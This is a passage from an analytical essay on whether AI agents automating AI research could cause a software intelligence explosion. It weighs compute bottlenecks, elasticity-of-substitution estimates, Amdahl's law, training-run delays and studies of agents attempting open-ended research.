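where s is the share of apples within the agents' reach, and h and a measure how much searching people and agents have done. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose that a tree has 100 apples, 60 of them low enough for AI agents to reach. Agents working alone quickly pick those 60 and then get nothing more, even if they keep going or there are twice as many of them. If people have already picked half of the apples at every height, the agents can add only 30, but 20 are left on the tree instead of 40. So agents can improve on the best human work and still be unable to replace the people who did it.

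The standard models predict that better AI will make research permanently faster. In this model, each new generation of agents brings a burst of improvements, after which progress returns to its earlier rate until more capable agents arrive. In practice, frequent releases would make the bursts hard to tell apart. The model also leaves out the help AI gives people with their own research.

Some evidence supports this pattern. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes since May 2024. Muon, a training method invented by people, cut the time by 21 per cent, while two changes made with the help of AI saved only about 1 per cent each. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to his own training code over two days. About 20 worked, for a total improvement of about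 11 per cent. He said he had missed these improvements himself, but that they were not groundbreaking research.

Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that the agents of that time could add the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work to a well-studied problem before getting stuck. Newer agents can presumably add more, so we can't judge from these examples how far today's systems can go.

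The model allows self-sustaining acceleration in a second version, where the agents get taller as they pick more apples in total. If growing by 10 centimetres lets them reach enough new apples to grow by another 12, they will keep growing faster as long as the apples are equally dense higher up. If the new apples add only 8 centimetres, the agents' growth dies out, like a software loop below its threshold. They can also get stuck below a bare stretch of the tree with plenty of apples above it. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach, which an average return over the whole history of the field can't measure.

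The best reply is that discoveries keep opening up new improvements to find. Cunningham and Shetty concede that each human discovery creates opportunities for discoveries by agents, and say that their model assumes it doesn't. Thorstad's analogy of a pond that nobody restocks leaves out the same possibility. In the training contest, people borrowed a way of connecting a network's layers from 2015 research on images, and later record-holders kept building on it. A new method like this comes with many settings to adjust and details to speed up, and agents already do that kind of work well.

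However, this isn't a reason to raise the historical estimates of the return. They come from periods in which people discovered new methods, including the transformer, so they already include the easier improvements that followed. The reply also leaves open who will find the next such method. If only people can, agents will repeatedly use up the easy improvements and then have to wait for a human discovery. If agents can find such methods themselves, they could keep making progress without waiting, and the historical return would be a better guide to what they could achieve.

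## Whether more thinking can replace scarce computing power

AI agents able to invent something as important as the transformer would still need chips to find out which of their ideas worked. A company could copy these agents in minutes, but it could not build more data centres that quickly.

The most serious objection to a software intelligence explosion applies even if AI could do all the thinking. A million AI researchers might speed up research a lot by writing code faster than people do, stopping hopeless experiments sooner and choosing better ones. But once every chip was running the most informative experiment anyone could devise, more thinking would add nothing. Ideas also get harder to find, so each further improvement would take more experiments, and with no new chips to run them on, progress would slow down again. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence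 Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this the best objection, though he thinks there is a good chance that it matters only in the late stages.

### A formula for two inputs that need each other

Economists often make this sort of argument precise with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

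Here K is experimental compute and L is research labour, both human and AI, each measured relative to today's level, which is set to 1. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ) for any mix of inputs. Labour can make up for missing compute without limit if the elasticity is at least one, but the scarcer input limits output if it is below one.

Epoch AI made the objection in this form, borrowing an elasticity of about 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing. If ρ is −0.4, the elasticity is 0.71. With a fixed stock of chips and ten times the labour, L^ρ falls from 1 to 0.40, while compute's term stays at 1. The average of the two terms is 0.70, and raising that to the power of 1/ρ, or −2.5, gives 2.4 times the research effort. A hundred times the labour gives 3.9 times the effort. No amount of labour can raise effort more than 5.7 times, because labour's term cannot fall below zero and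 compute's term keeps the average above 0.5.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |

The elasticity makes little difference at first but an enormous one later. Davidson and Houlden's median forecast of an eightfold speed-up on the day AI takes over research would be impossible in the second row, however many AI researchers the company ran.

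The ceiling rises in proportion to the number of chips. If the stock of chips grew 3.3-fold in a year, as the world's stock recently has, a ceiling of 5.7 would rise to about 19. The objection is therefore much stronger against an explosion that takes a few months than against one that takes several years.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out how the elasticity affects whether acceleration can sustain itself when chips are fixed and AI can fully replace human researchers. If the elasticity is above one, a return to research above one is enough. If it is below one, extra labour eventually stops helping, so progress can explode only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. But if improvements did get easier to find, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

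With an elasticity of exactly one, adding labour can raise research effort without limit, but labour is still only part of that effort. If compute accounts for two-thirds of it, doubling the labour raises effort by only 26 per cent, and the return to research has to exceed three. Estimates for AI software run from about 0.4 to well above 2, so few of them would be high enough. However, Eth and Davidson had already lowered their range partly because chips would be fixed, so applying both corrections in full would count some of the same problem twice.

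Forecasts can also leave this problem out altogether. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* deliberately excludes the compute needed for experiments and training, and 49 per cent of its simulations produce a software intelligence explosion. The model does limit the chips available to run AI researchers. If AI learns to do more research tasks but becomes no more efficient to run, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks, and each task gets less computing power. Adding a need for experiments would presumably lower the 49 per cent.

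### What AI companies' spending suggests

An elasticity from factories is a poor substitute for one from AI companies. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate an elasticity for AI companies from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their research between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024. Over this period computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more easily a company can replace researchers with chips, the more its number of chips per researcher should have risen in response, with no rise if it needs the two in fixed proportions.

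The first estimate, which counted computing power in the ordinary way, was an elasticity of 2.58. When researchers became 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, laboratories used about 2.6 per cent more compute per employee. On this estimate, researchers and compute are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead. Computing power had become cheaper, but the largest models had grown so fast that the cost of an experiment at their scale had risen faster than wages. If researchers could replace such experiments, laboratories should have shifted towards researchers. They had not, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve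 nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

Data from the same four companies therefore support both the conclusion that there is no ceiling and the conclusion that research has already reached one. The second estimate rests on especially weak data. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each laboratory used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same for every company in every year. They concede that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true fraction changed. An assumed fraction that was too low throughout would not affect the estimate.

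The first estimate is not very secure either. It comes from 27 observations, and the staff figures include people who do no research. With a different method of calculating compute prices, the elasticity falls from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results of such checks qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below one implies a ceiling on research effort. Still, 0.89 is close enough to one that the difference could be due to chance, and with equal weights it would let research effort rise about 300-fold before reaching that ceiling.

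There is a decent argument for each version. The first uses better data. But allowing for the size of the largest models completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if computing power were the right thing to count. Both authors later worked on Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which describes the findings as inconclusive. The choice between the two estimates depends on whether researchers can learn what they need to know from small experiments.

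### Reasons to expect a higher ceiling

Davidson first replies that estimates from manufacturing are weak evidence about AI. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually find production methods that use more of whatever they have plenty of. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

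This is a good reason to distrust the figure of 5.7, but it gives little support for any particular higher figure. Factories adapting over decades usually buy new machines, whereas a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could only find better uses for the chips it already had.

Another reply is that the economic estimates cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them better. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. If they are right, human talent alone would be enough to exceed a ceiling of 5.7. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible because a better researcher learns more from each experiment.

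Davidson's most important reply is that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the number of chips, and better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for 100 experiments that each train a model to a certain level. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run 200. If the same improvements also double the work its AI researchers do, both inputs double, and the CES formula gives twice the research effort whatever the elasticity is. Chips would then no longer be a separate obstacle, and the outcome would again depend on the return to research.

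A sceptic can answer that the laboratory needs to know what works in its largest models. If a useful test takes 1 per cent of its compute, the laboratory can run 100 tests before the improvement and 100 after it. The later tests use better models, but the laboratory still has only 100 tests to learn from.

Forethought replies that if experiments near the size of the largest training runs were essential, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the past decade, those runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size. Davidson believes progress did not slow. This is a fair challenge, but the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress assumes a constant rate, so it could not have detected a slowdown. Individual laboratories may also have spent more to keep running as many large experiments as before, even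 as the world's total capacity for them fell.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raises a different problem for the formula. He roughly estimates that the compute available for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold since 2012, while the labour going into leading AI research has grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the elasticity were 0.71 and the two inputs mattered equally today, compute would have been so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have raised research effort by only about 1 per cent, which is hard to believe.

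His argument seriously weakens the formula if K means computing power. It weakens the formula much less if K means the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which has not grown 100-million-fold and may have fallen. The sceptic can also explain why laboratories keep spending so heavily on chips as chips get cheaper, since they must do so to keep running the same number of large experiments. So this dispute, like the difference between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, depends on whether K should mean computing power or large experiments.

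In principle, thinking can replace computing power entirely. Davidson credits Greenblatt with the example of a very large number of AI researchers who simulate an experiment by doing the neural network's arithmetic in their heads. This is not a practical research method, because the AI researchers would themselves run on chips. In practice, AI can improve by several routes, including better data and better software around a finished model, and a shortage of chips would have to block all of them to stop progress.

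Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that within this range it makes little difference in the early stages. This seems to understate the difference slightly, since a thousand times the labour raises research effort 10-fold at 0.83 and 32-fold at 1. Even Davidson, the main critic of the objection, puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion below half, at 10 to 40 per cent. He defines such an explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) within a year and without new hardware.

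### Gains that needed larger training runs

A shortage of chips can also limit progress after a discovery, because some algorithms show their full value only in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most individual improvements reduced compute needs by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, reduced them by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate effects. These small-model gains account for very little of the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 implied by Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress.

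Much of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM came from training larger models. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending these trends puts the gap at about 77 times for a typical 2017 training budget and several hundred times for a 2023 one. Much of that later growth required no new idea, because companies were training bigger versions of an architecture that already existed. A laboratory limited to its 2017 chips would have missed this part of the progress.

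The other large gain came from better balancing the size of a model against the amount of text used to train it, and this gain is also greater in large runs. By 2023, on these extrapolations, all the improvements together had cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. The two improvements that depend on the size of the run account for 88 per cent of this reduction, measured logarithmically. In very small training runs, total progress since 2012 may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

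The largest model in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, so a small error in the slope of either curve becomes a large error when extrapolated to 2023 budgets. Few people have tried to tune large LSTMs well, and better settings might narrow the gap. Even so, the gap already widens as models improve within the measured range, as researchers had suspected in several studies.

If this pattern continues, past algorithmic progress overstates what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the point with a deliberately extreme model:

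capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. Any amount of brilliant research beyond that point is useless until the company gets more chips.

Good ideas can also be hard to recognise in small experiments. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was much smaller in small models, and another new design might even look worse than the old one until someone trained a large version. However, the same experiments suggest that routine changes made since 2017 help about equally at every size tested. Small experiments may therefore be reliable for testing routine improvements but misleading for the rare changes that have mattered most. If so, automated researchers could do plenty of useful work on a fixed stock of chips,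 but would find it harder to discover another advance as important as the transformer.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the pattern. Companies knew they would soon have far more computing power, so they looked for algorithms that would make good use of it. Only academics with little compute had much reason to search for methods that made ever better use of the same small training run. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would also have that reason, and might find improvements that people never looked for.

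The public contest to train a small language model quickly gives some support to the idea that progress at small scale has been slow partly for lack of interest. Contestants try to get the most out of a small run, and they cut the training time about 32-fold in roughly two years, far faster than the 1.5-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models. The two figures are not directly comparable, because contestants can also save time by using the chips better without reducing the amount of computation, and because they began with code that nobody had fully optimised. But if lack of interest did slow progress, the historical rate underestimates how fast research on fixed chips could advance.

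### Chips, electricity and money

Laboratories already spend heavily on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite ratios for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of models that are similar to the 90 per cent estimate for OpenAI in 2024. They also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If laboratories budget sensibly, 10 per cent more compute currently helps research more than 10 per cent more staff. But we can't tell from budget shares what would happen with a thousand times the staff, because that depends on the elasticity of substitution.

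AI systems that do research would compete with experiments for the same chips, and this competition has begun. OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems, which suggests that it now values AI labour much more highly. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, but a rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent would leave far more compute for experiments than a rise from 0.5 to 50 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the share is probably still low.

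The world's stock of AI chips is also growing, currently doubling about every seven months. The compute used to train leading models has grown even faster, by four to five times a year since 2010. If both rates continued, the world's chips could support roughly a quarter fewer of the largest training runs each year, even as the supply of chips grew quickly.

Shortages of electricity or money, or local opposition, could slow growth in computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite press figures showing that local opposition in the United States ended at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years. Such opposition can delay growth without ending it, since companies can try to build elsewhere.

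Money is a firmer limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the industry spends $200 billion on chips in one year and triples its spending every year. Annual spending reaches $5.4 trillion after three years and nearly $50 trillion after five, which is more than the annual output of the United States. Better chips reduce the spending needed for a given amount of computing power, but not by enough to sustain such growth for long. AI companies' revenue has recently grown about threefold a year, but they still rely mainly on investors. Unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster, the industry will eventually be unable to raise enough money to sustain this growth.

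The timing of automation therefore matters. If AI takes over research while the chip stock is still tripling each year, the growing supply of experiments could hide a low elasticity of substitution for some time. If it takes over after chip growth has slowed, any shortage of experiments will show up sooner.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that more modelling of the existing data will not resolve this disagreement, and that researchers should run experiments. One would give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. Another would test how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. A third would separate the gains from better training data and better algorithms, because published models usually differ in both. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that tests at the largest scale need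 as much compute as a leading model, which few organisations have.

Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are a start on the second proposal, though only with tiny models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has run a test related to the first. It gave an AI agent increasing budgets to speed up the training of the small model from the public contest, counting the cost of both running the agent and the chips for its experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agent found the first improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed, and their returns fell much more slowly.

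The result comes from a single run of one agent, but it helps show whether a lack of chips holds agents back. Each experiment in this contest takes only minutes, so the agent had plenty of computing power. It still got stuck, and more compute did not supply what it lacked. A shortage of experiments may become the main obstacle only once agents have good enough ideas to test.

A randomised trial that varied both labour and compute would give more direct evidence. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed this among the data they would like laboratories to produce. Because such a trial would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour instead of human labour, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

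The survey would be cheap, but doubling the labour is too small a change to answer the question. With equal weights, doubling raises research effort by 38 per cent if the elasticity is 0.71, 41 per cent if it is 1, and 47 per cent if it is 2.58, and no manager could tell these increases apart. The survey could only test the extreme possibility that extra researchers achieve nothing. With a hundred times the labour, the same three elasticities give about 4, 10 and 35 times the research effort, and even a rough experiment should detect that difference. A laboratory cannot hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it could give some teams a hundred times as much AI labour as others while keeping their experimental compute the same.

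## How waiting, trial and error and missing data limit speed

A laboratory with a hundred times as much AI labour would not get results a hundred times sooner, even with all the chips it wanted. Large training runs can take months, people still make some of the decisions, and some training data has to be produced before models can learn from it.

More chips shorten some kinds of waiting but not others. Suppose a laboratory wants to run ten experiments that take a day each. If none depends on the others, a laboratory with enough chips can run them all at once and finish in a day. If each depends on the result of the one before, they take at least ten days, however many chips the laboratory has and however fast its researchers think.

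### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall gain when only part of a process gets faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 80 days' worth of the work a hundred times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to 0.8, the other 20 stay as they were, and the project takes 20.8 days, so it is 4.8 times as fast. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times as fast,

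overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would be only five times as fast as it was originally. The 20 days that AI can't shorten now make up 96 per cent of the total. Making AI's part another hundred times faster would save less than a day, whereas halving those 20 days would make the project 9.3 times as fast as it was originally.

As Anthropic's engineers produced more code with Claude, human review of the code became a new bottleneck. Claude now checks proposed changes too, and in a retrospective test it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so Claude is a useful addition to human review, but the test doesn't show whether Claude could replace it. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found no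 convincing evidence of major bottlenecks over the next year. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge how much such bottlenecks matter.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the project stays the same, but people tend to take on different work when labour becomes cheaper. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would have done without AI, so the company gained useful fixes but didn't save four years. Adding up such estimates would exaggerate how much faster Anthropic's research had become.

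### A fixed wait in every round

The same reasoning applies to a self-improvement loop in which one step always takes the same time. Suppose a step that nobody can shorten, such as a long training run, adds three months to every round of the series in which researchers double their own speed after 18 months, then 9, then 4.5.

| Doubling | Without the wait | With a three-month wait |
|---|---|---|
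| First | 18 months | 21 months |
| Second | 9 months | 12 months |
| Third | 4.5 months | 7.5 months |
| Fifth | 1.1 months | 4.1 months |
| Tenth | About a day | 3 months |

The wait adds only a sixth to the length of the first round but accounts for nearly all of the tenth. With the wait, ten doublings take about 66 months instead of 36, and the later ones take about three months each. Progress then becomes steady exponential growth, which never reaches infinity.

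Doubling every three months would still be extremely fast. It is a 16-fold improvement every year, and each round would take a seventh as long as the first. With a fixed wait of a year, the first doubling would take 30 months and later ones would settle at 12, so progress would end up only two and a half times as fast as it began. So whether a delay prevents an intelligence explosion in the looser sense depends on how long the delay is.

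Laboratories have some control over how long training takes. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a laboratory can train the same model in six weeks instead of three months, or keep the three-month run and train a more capable model. It can also split the gain, but the part used to shorten the run cannot also improve the model.

The example also assumes that each round brings one doubling. AI researchers could keep working during a training run and put everything they found into the next one. If they found four doublings' worth of improvements in three months, the technology would improve 16-fold per round. But some of the most useful information, such as how a new design behaves at full size, might not be available until the run ends. A fixed wait therefore firmly limits how often a laboratory can learn from its largest models, but it limits how much the laboratory can improve them each round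 far less.

### Growth spurts

The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect follow the same arithmetic, with computing power in place of time. In their example, training needs two processes whose computing costs add up, so that

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A is overall efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose that both processes start out equally costly and AI can improve only the second. Doubling its efficiency raises overall efficiency by a third. A tenfold improvement raises it by 82 per cent, and a hundredfold improvement by 98 per cent, but it can never more than double.

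At the start, a 1 per cent improvement in the second process makes training 0.5 per cent more efficient overall. After the process has improved tenfold, another 1 per cent adds only 0.09 per cent. A laboratory that measured its feedback loop early in such a spurt could correctly find that progress was sustaining itself, yet see the acceleration disappear soon afterwards. The acceleration would resume only if AI also learned to improve the other process.

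Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will help most where checking a result takes little time or compute. A laboratory can quickly find out whether a change makes a finished model run faster, but finding out whether a new architecture is better can require a large training run. If they are right, the parts of AI development that are slow to check will come to limit the rest.

### Trial and error with a quick score

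Anthropic gives every model it releases the same test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

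Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that the result doesn't mean real training became 52 times as fast. The human figure covers at most a day's work, so people might reach 52 if they had longer. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code, and it shows that AI improved greatly at this kind of task in less than a year.

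The task suits AI unusually well because each attempt gets a score almost at once, and that score measures exactly what the researchers care about. An agent can make many bad guesses with little harm, because the timer shows which changes to keep.

Anthropic has also tried this on the less tidy problem of how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Each method's score was the share it closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97 per cent using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power.

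However, people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The agents were very good at raising the score, but the score only partly predicted what would work in practice, and it took a separate test on larger models to show this.

### Research without a score

Much research has no score of this kind. The researcher has to decide what would count as an answer, notice that an approach has failed, and think of another. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do this. Agents tried to answer the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would any conference submission. Because the papers were unpublished,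 the agents could not have seen the findings in training or looked them up.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it has seen before. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, additional credit for renting chips, and full web access. The original authors helped set these budgets, which they considered large enough for the question.

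The agents ran hundreds of experiments and did all the engineering. Nearly everyone Kirgis and his colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but the agents fixed almost everything that broke. The original authors found the agents' early ideas reasonable and similar to their own first attempts, and they found a few of the minor results interesting. But they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

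The agents had given up their best ideas too early. They tested each idea on small or artificial datasets and dropped it when the first results were poor. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could work, an inference one reviewer called "a huge leap".

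Both agents spent less than half of their model budget and finished before the deadline. They could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues think more time would have produced longer papers with the same weaknesses.

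The researchers repeated the experiment on the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and leaving little for testing the best one properly. It did find a real-world dataset, which was an improvement, but it made no new contribution either.

This is good evidence that the agents were much better at running experiments than at interpreting them. It is weak evidence about AI research in general, because there were only two papers and the reviewers knew an AI system had written what they were grading. The reviewers had also already answered the questions in their own way, and might have marked down a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near,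 and they have released most of the material so others can check their judgement. They plan to test newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.

### Research judgement

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers at leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Fifteen made the same distinction between having good research ideas and carrying out experiments, and they often expected AI to have more difficulty with the ideas. Two said that AI can produce any number of ideas and that the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad.

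Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews, and data came up in five. One researcher at an AI company called human time a key constraint, but expected that constraint to disappear once models could reliably judge their own answers. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

It is hard to know whom to believe. Company researchers see unreleased models and have watched earlier objections fail, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take those jobs, and their employers need to impress investors. Academics told the interviewers that scepticism is part of their culture. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, so the sample was not random. The interviews are also a year old, which is a long time in this field, though the distinction drawn in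 them fits the results of Kirgis and colleagues well.

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, uses a similar distinction to argue against an explosion. He identifies three assumptions behind the usual story:

- AI models can keep improving themselves.
- Each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last.
- The process doesn't lose efficiency as it goes on.

Lambert expects AI to become central to its own development, but thinks that friction will undermine all three assumptions and that progress will look more linear than exponential.

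Lambert thinks one source of friction is that the range of research that agents can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single measure, such as how well a model predicts text, but a model that scores better is not always more useful to people. The best researchers make many improvements work together. He estimates that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty in post-training comes from gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse at other things.

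That judgement comes from experience rather than measurement, but it explains why a large gain on one score might do little for the next model. It doesn't by itself imply linear progress. Suppose a 10 per cent improvement would lead to a further 18 per cent without friction, and friction wastes a third of every gain. The further improvement is then 12 per cent, so progress still accelerates. For progress to be linear, the losses would have to grow as the process speeds up. Lambert expects them to, arguing that adding more agents and computing power to a problem produces more repetition. The two Claude agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had money left over and no new ideas, which fits his expectation, but two projects can't show how the losses change with scale.

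Anthropic's first reply is that AI progress rarely depends on brilliant ideas. Advances like the transformer come years apart, and in between researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. Anthropic says choosing directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If it were 5 per cent, research could become up to 20 times as fast under Amdahl's law, even if AI never developed any judgement.

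This is a strong point, and Kirgis and colleagues accept that they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. But the 20-fold figure holds only if choosing directions takes no longer when there are 20 times as many results to think about. Anthropic's staff now have far more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue, which suggests that choosing does take longer.

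The other reply is that AI's judgement is improving. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher went in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whose next step was better. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64 per cent.

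Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when people chose badly. In another 127 cases, where the human's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. So the models could often improve on poor decisions but seldom on good ones. Nobody knows how often each kind of moment occurs in ordinary research, so we can't tell from this whether a laboratory would do better by always following the model's advice. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is still a sign of improvement, assuming that the Claude model judged fairly.

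### Avoiding slow experiments

Choosing experiments well also saves time, because a laboratory then needs fewer of them. If each experiment takes a month, one in ten is useful, and the laboratory runs them one at a time, it waits ten months on average for a useful result. If its researchers could rule out half the experiments in advance without losing any useful ones, the average wait would fall to five months with no additional chips.

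If a model could predict the result of an experiment, the laboratory might not need to run it. Anthropic's test of next steps is relevant because the models had to choose without seeing what happened next. There is another hint in Kirgis and colleagues' study, where the agents never recommended acceptance when they reviewed their own drafts. The human experts agreed, although one outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record as the agents' own reviews, and we can't tell whether those reviews could recognise good research.

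Laboratories can also replace a slow experiment with a smaller one. If an hour-long test on a small model gives the right answer, researchers don't have to wait three months for a large training run. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small tests work better for routine improvements than for the rare ones whose benefits grow with the size of the training run.

Small tests can make an idea look better or worse than it is. Anthropic's agents produced a result that did not carry over cleanly to larger models. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study used small tests to reject promising ideas, some of which might have survived a better experiment. Faster testing would have let these agents reject more ideas per day, but it would not have made the tests more reliable.

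A laboratory would shorten its average wait considerably if it used small tests to rule out clear failures and kept its large runs for ideas that remain uncertain. The rare idea whose value appears only at full size would still need a full-size run to confirm it.

### Data from the world

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by counting all improvement that more computing power doesn't explain. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of this improvement comes from better training data. He says the open language models Qwen3 and Llama 2 have practically identical architecture and training methods, but Qwen3, the newer one, is far better. He credits the difference almost entirely to data that covers more of what developers want models to do. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included vast numbers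 of artificial maths, coding and multiple-choice questions.

AI companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write some of this data. Millidge put the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply it, at about a billion dollars each. If progress depends on people writing down what they know, an automated researcher can't speed it up just by thinking faster. Millidge admitted that he was relying on experience rather than detailed evidence. He proposed testing his argument by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same computing power.

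*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment of nearly this kind. The researchers took one public training method and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget they tried, six years of better data reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for six years of better models and training methods.

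This supports Millidge, but the effects of data and methods aren't fully separate. When the experimenters changed both together, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the period. Multiplying the separate effects would have predicted a 44-fold gain. The models were also tiny by current standards. Small models have limited capacity and benefit more from carefully chosen text, while many new methods may have mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

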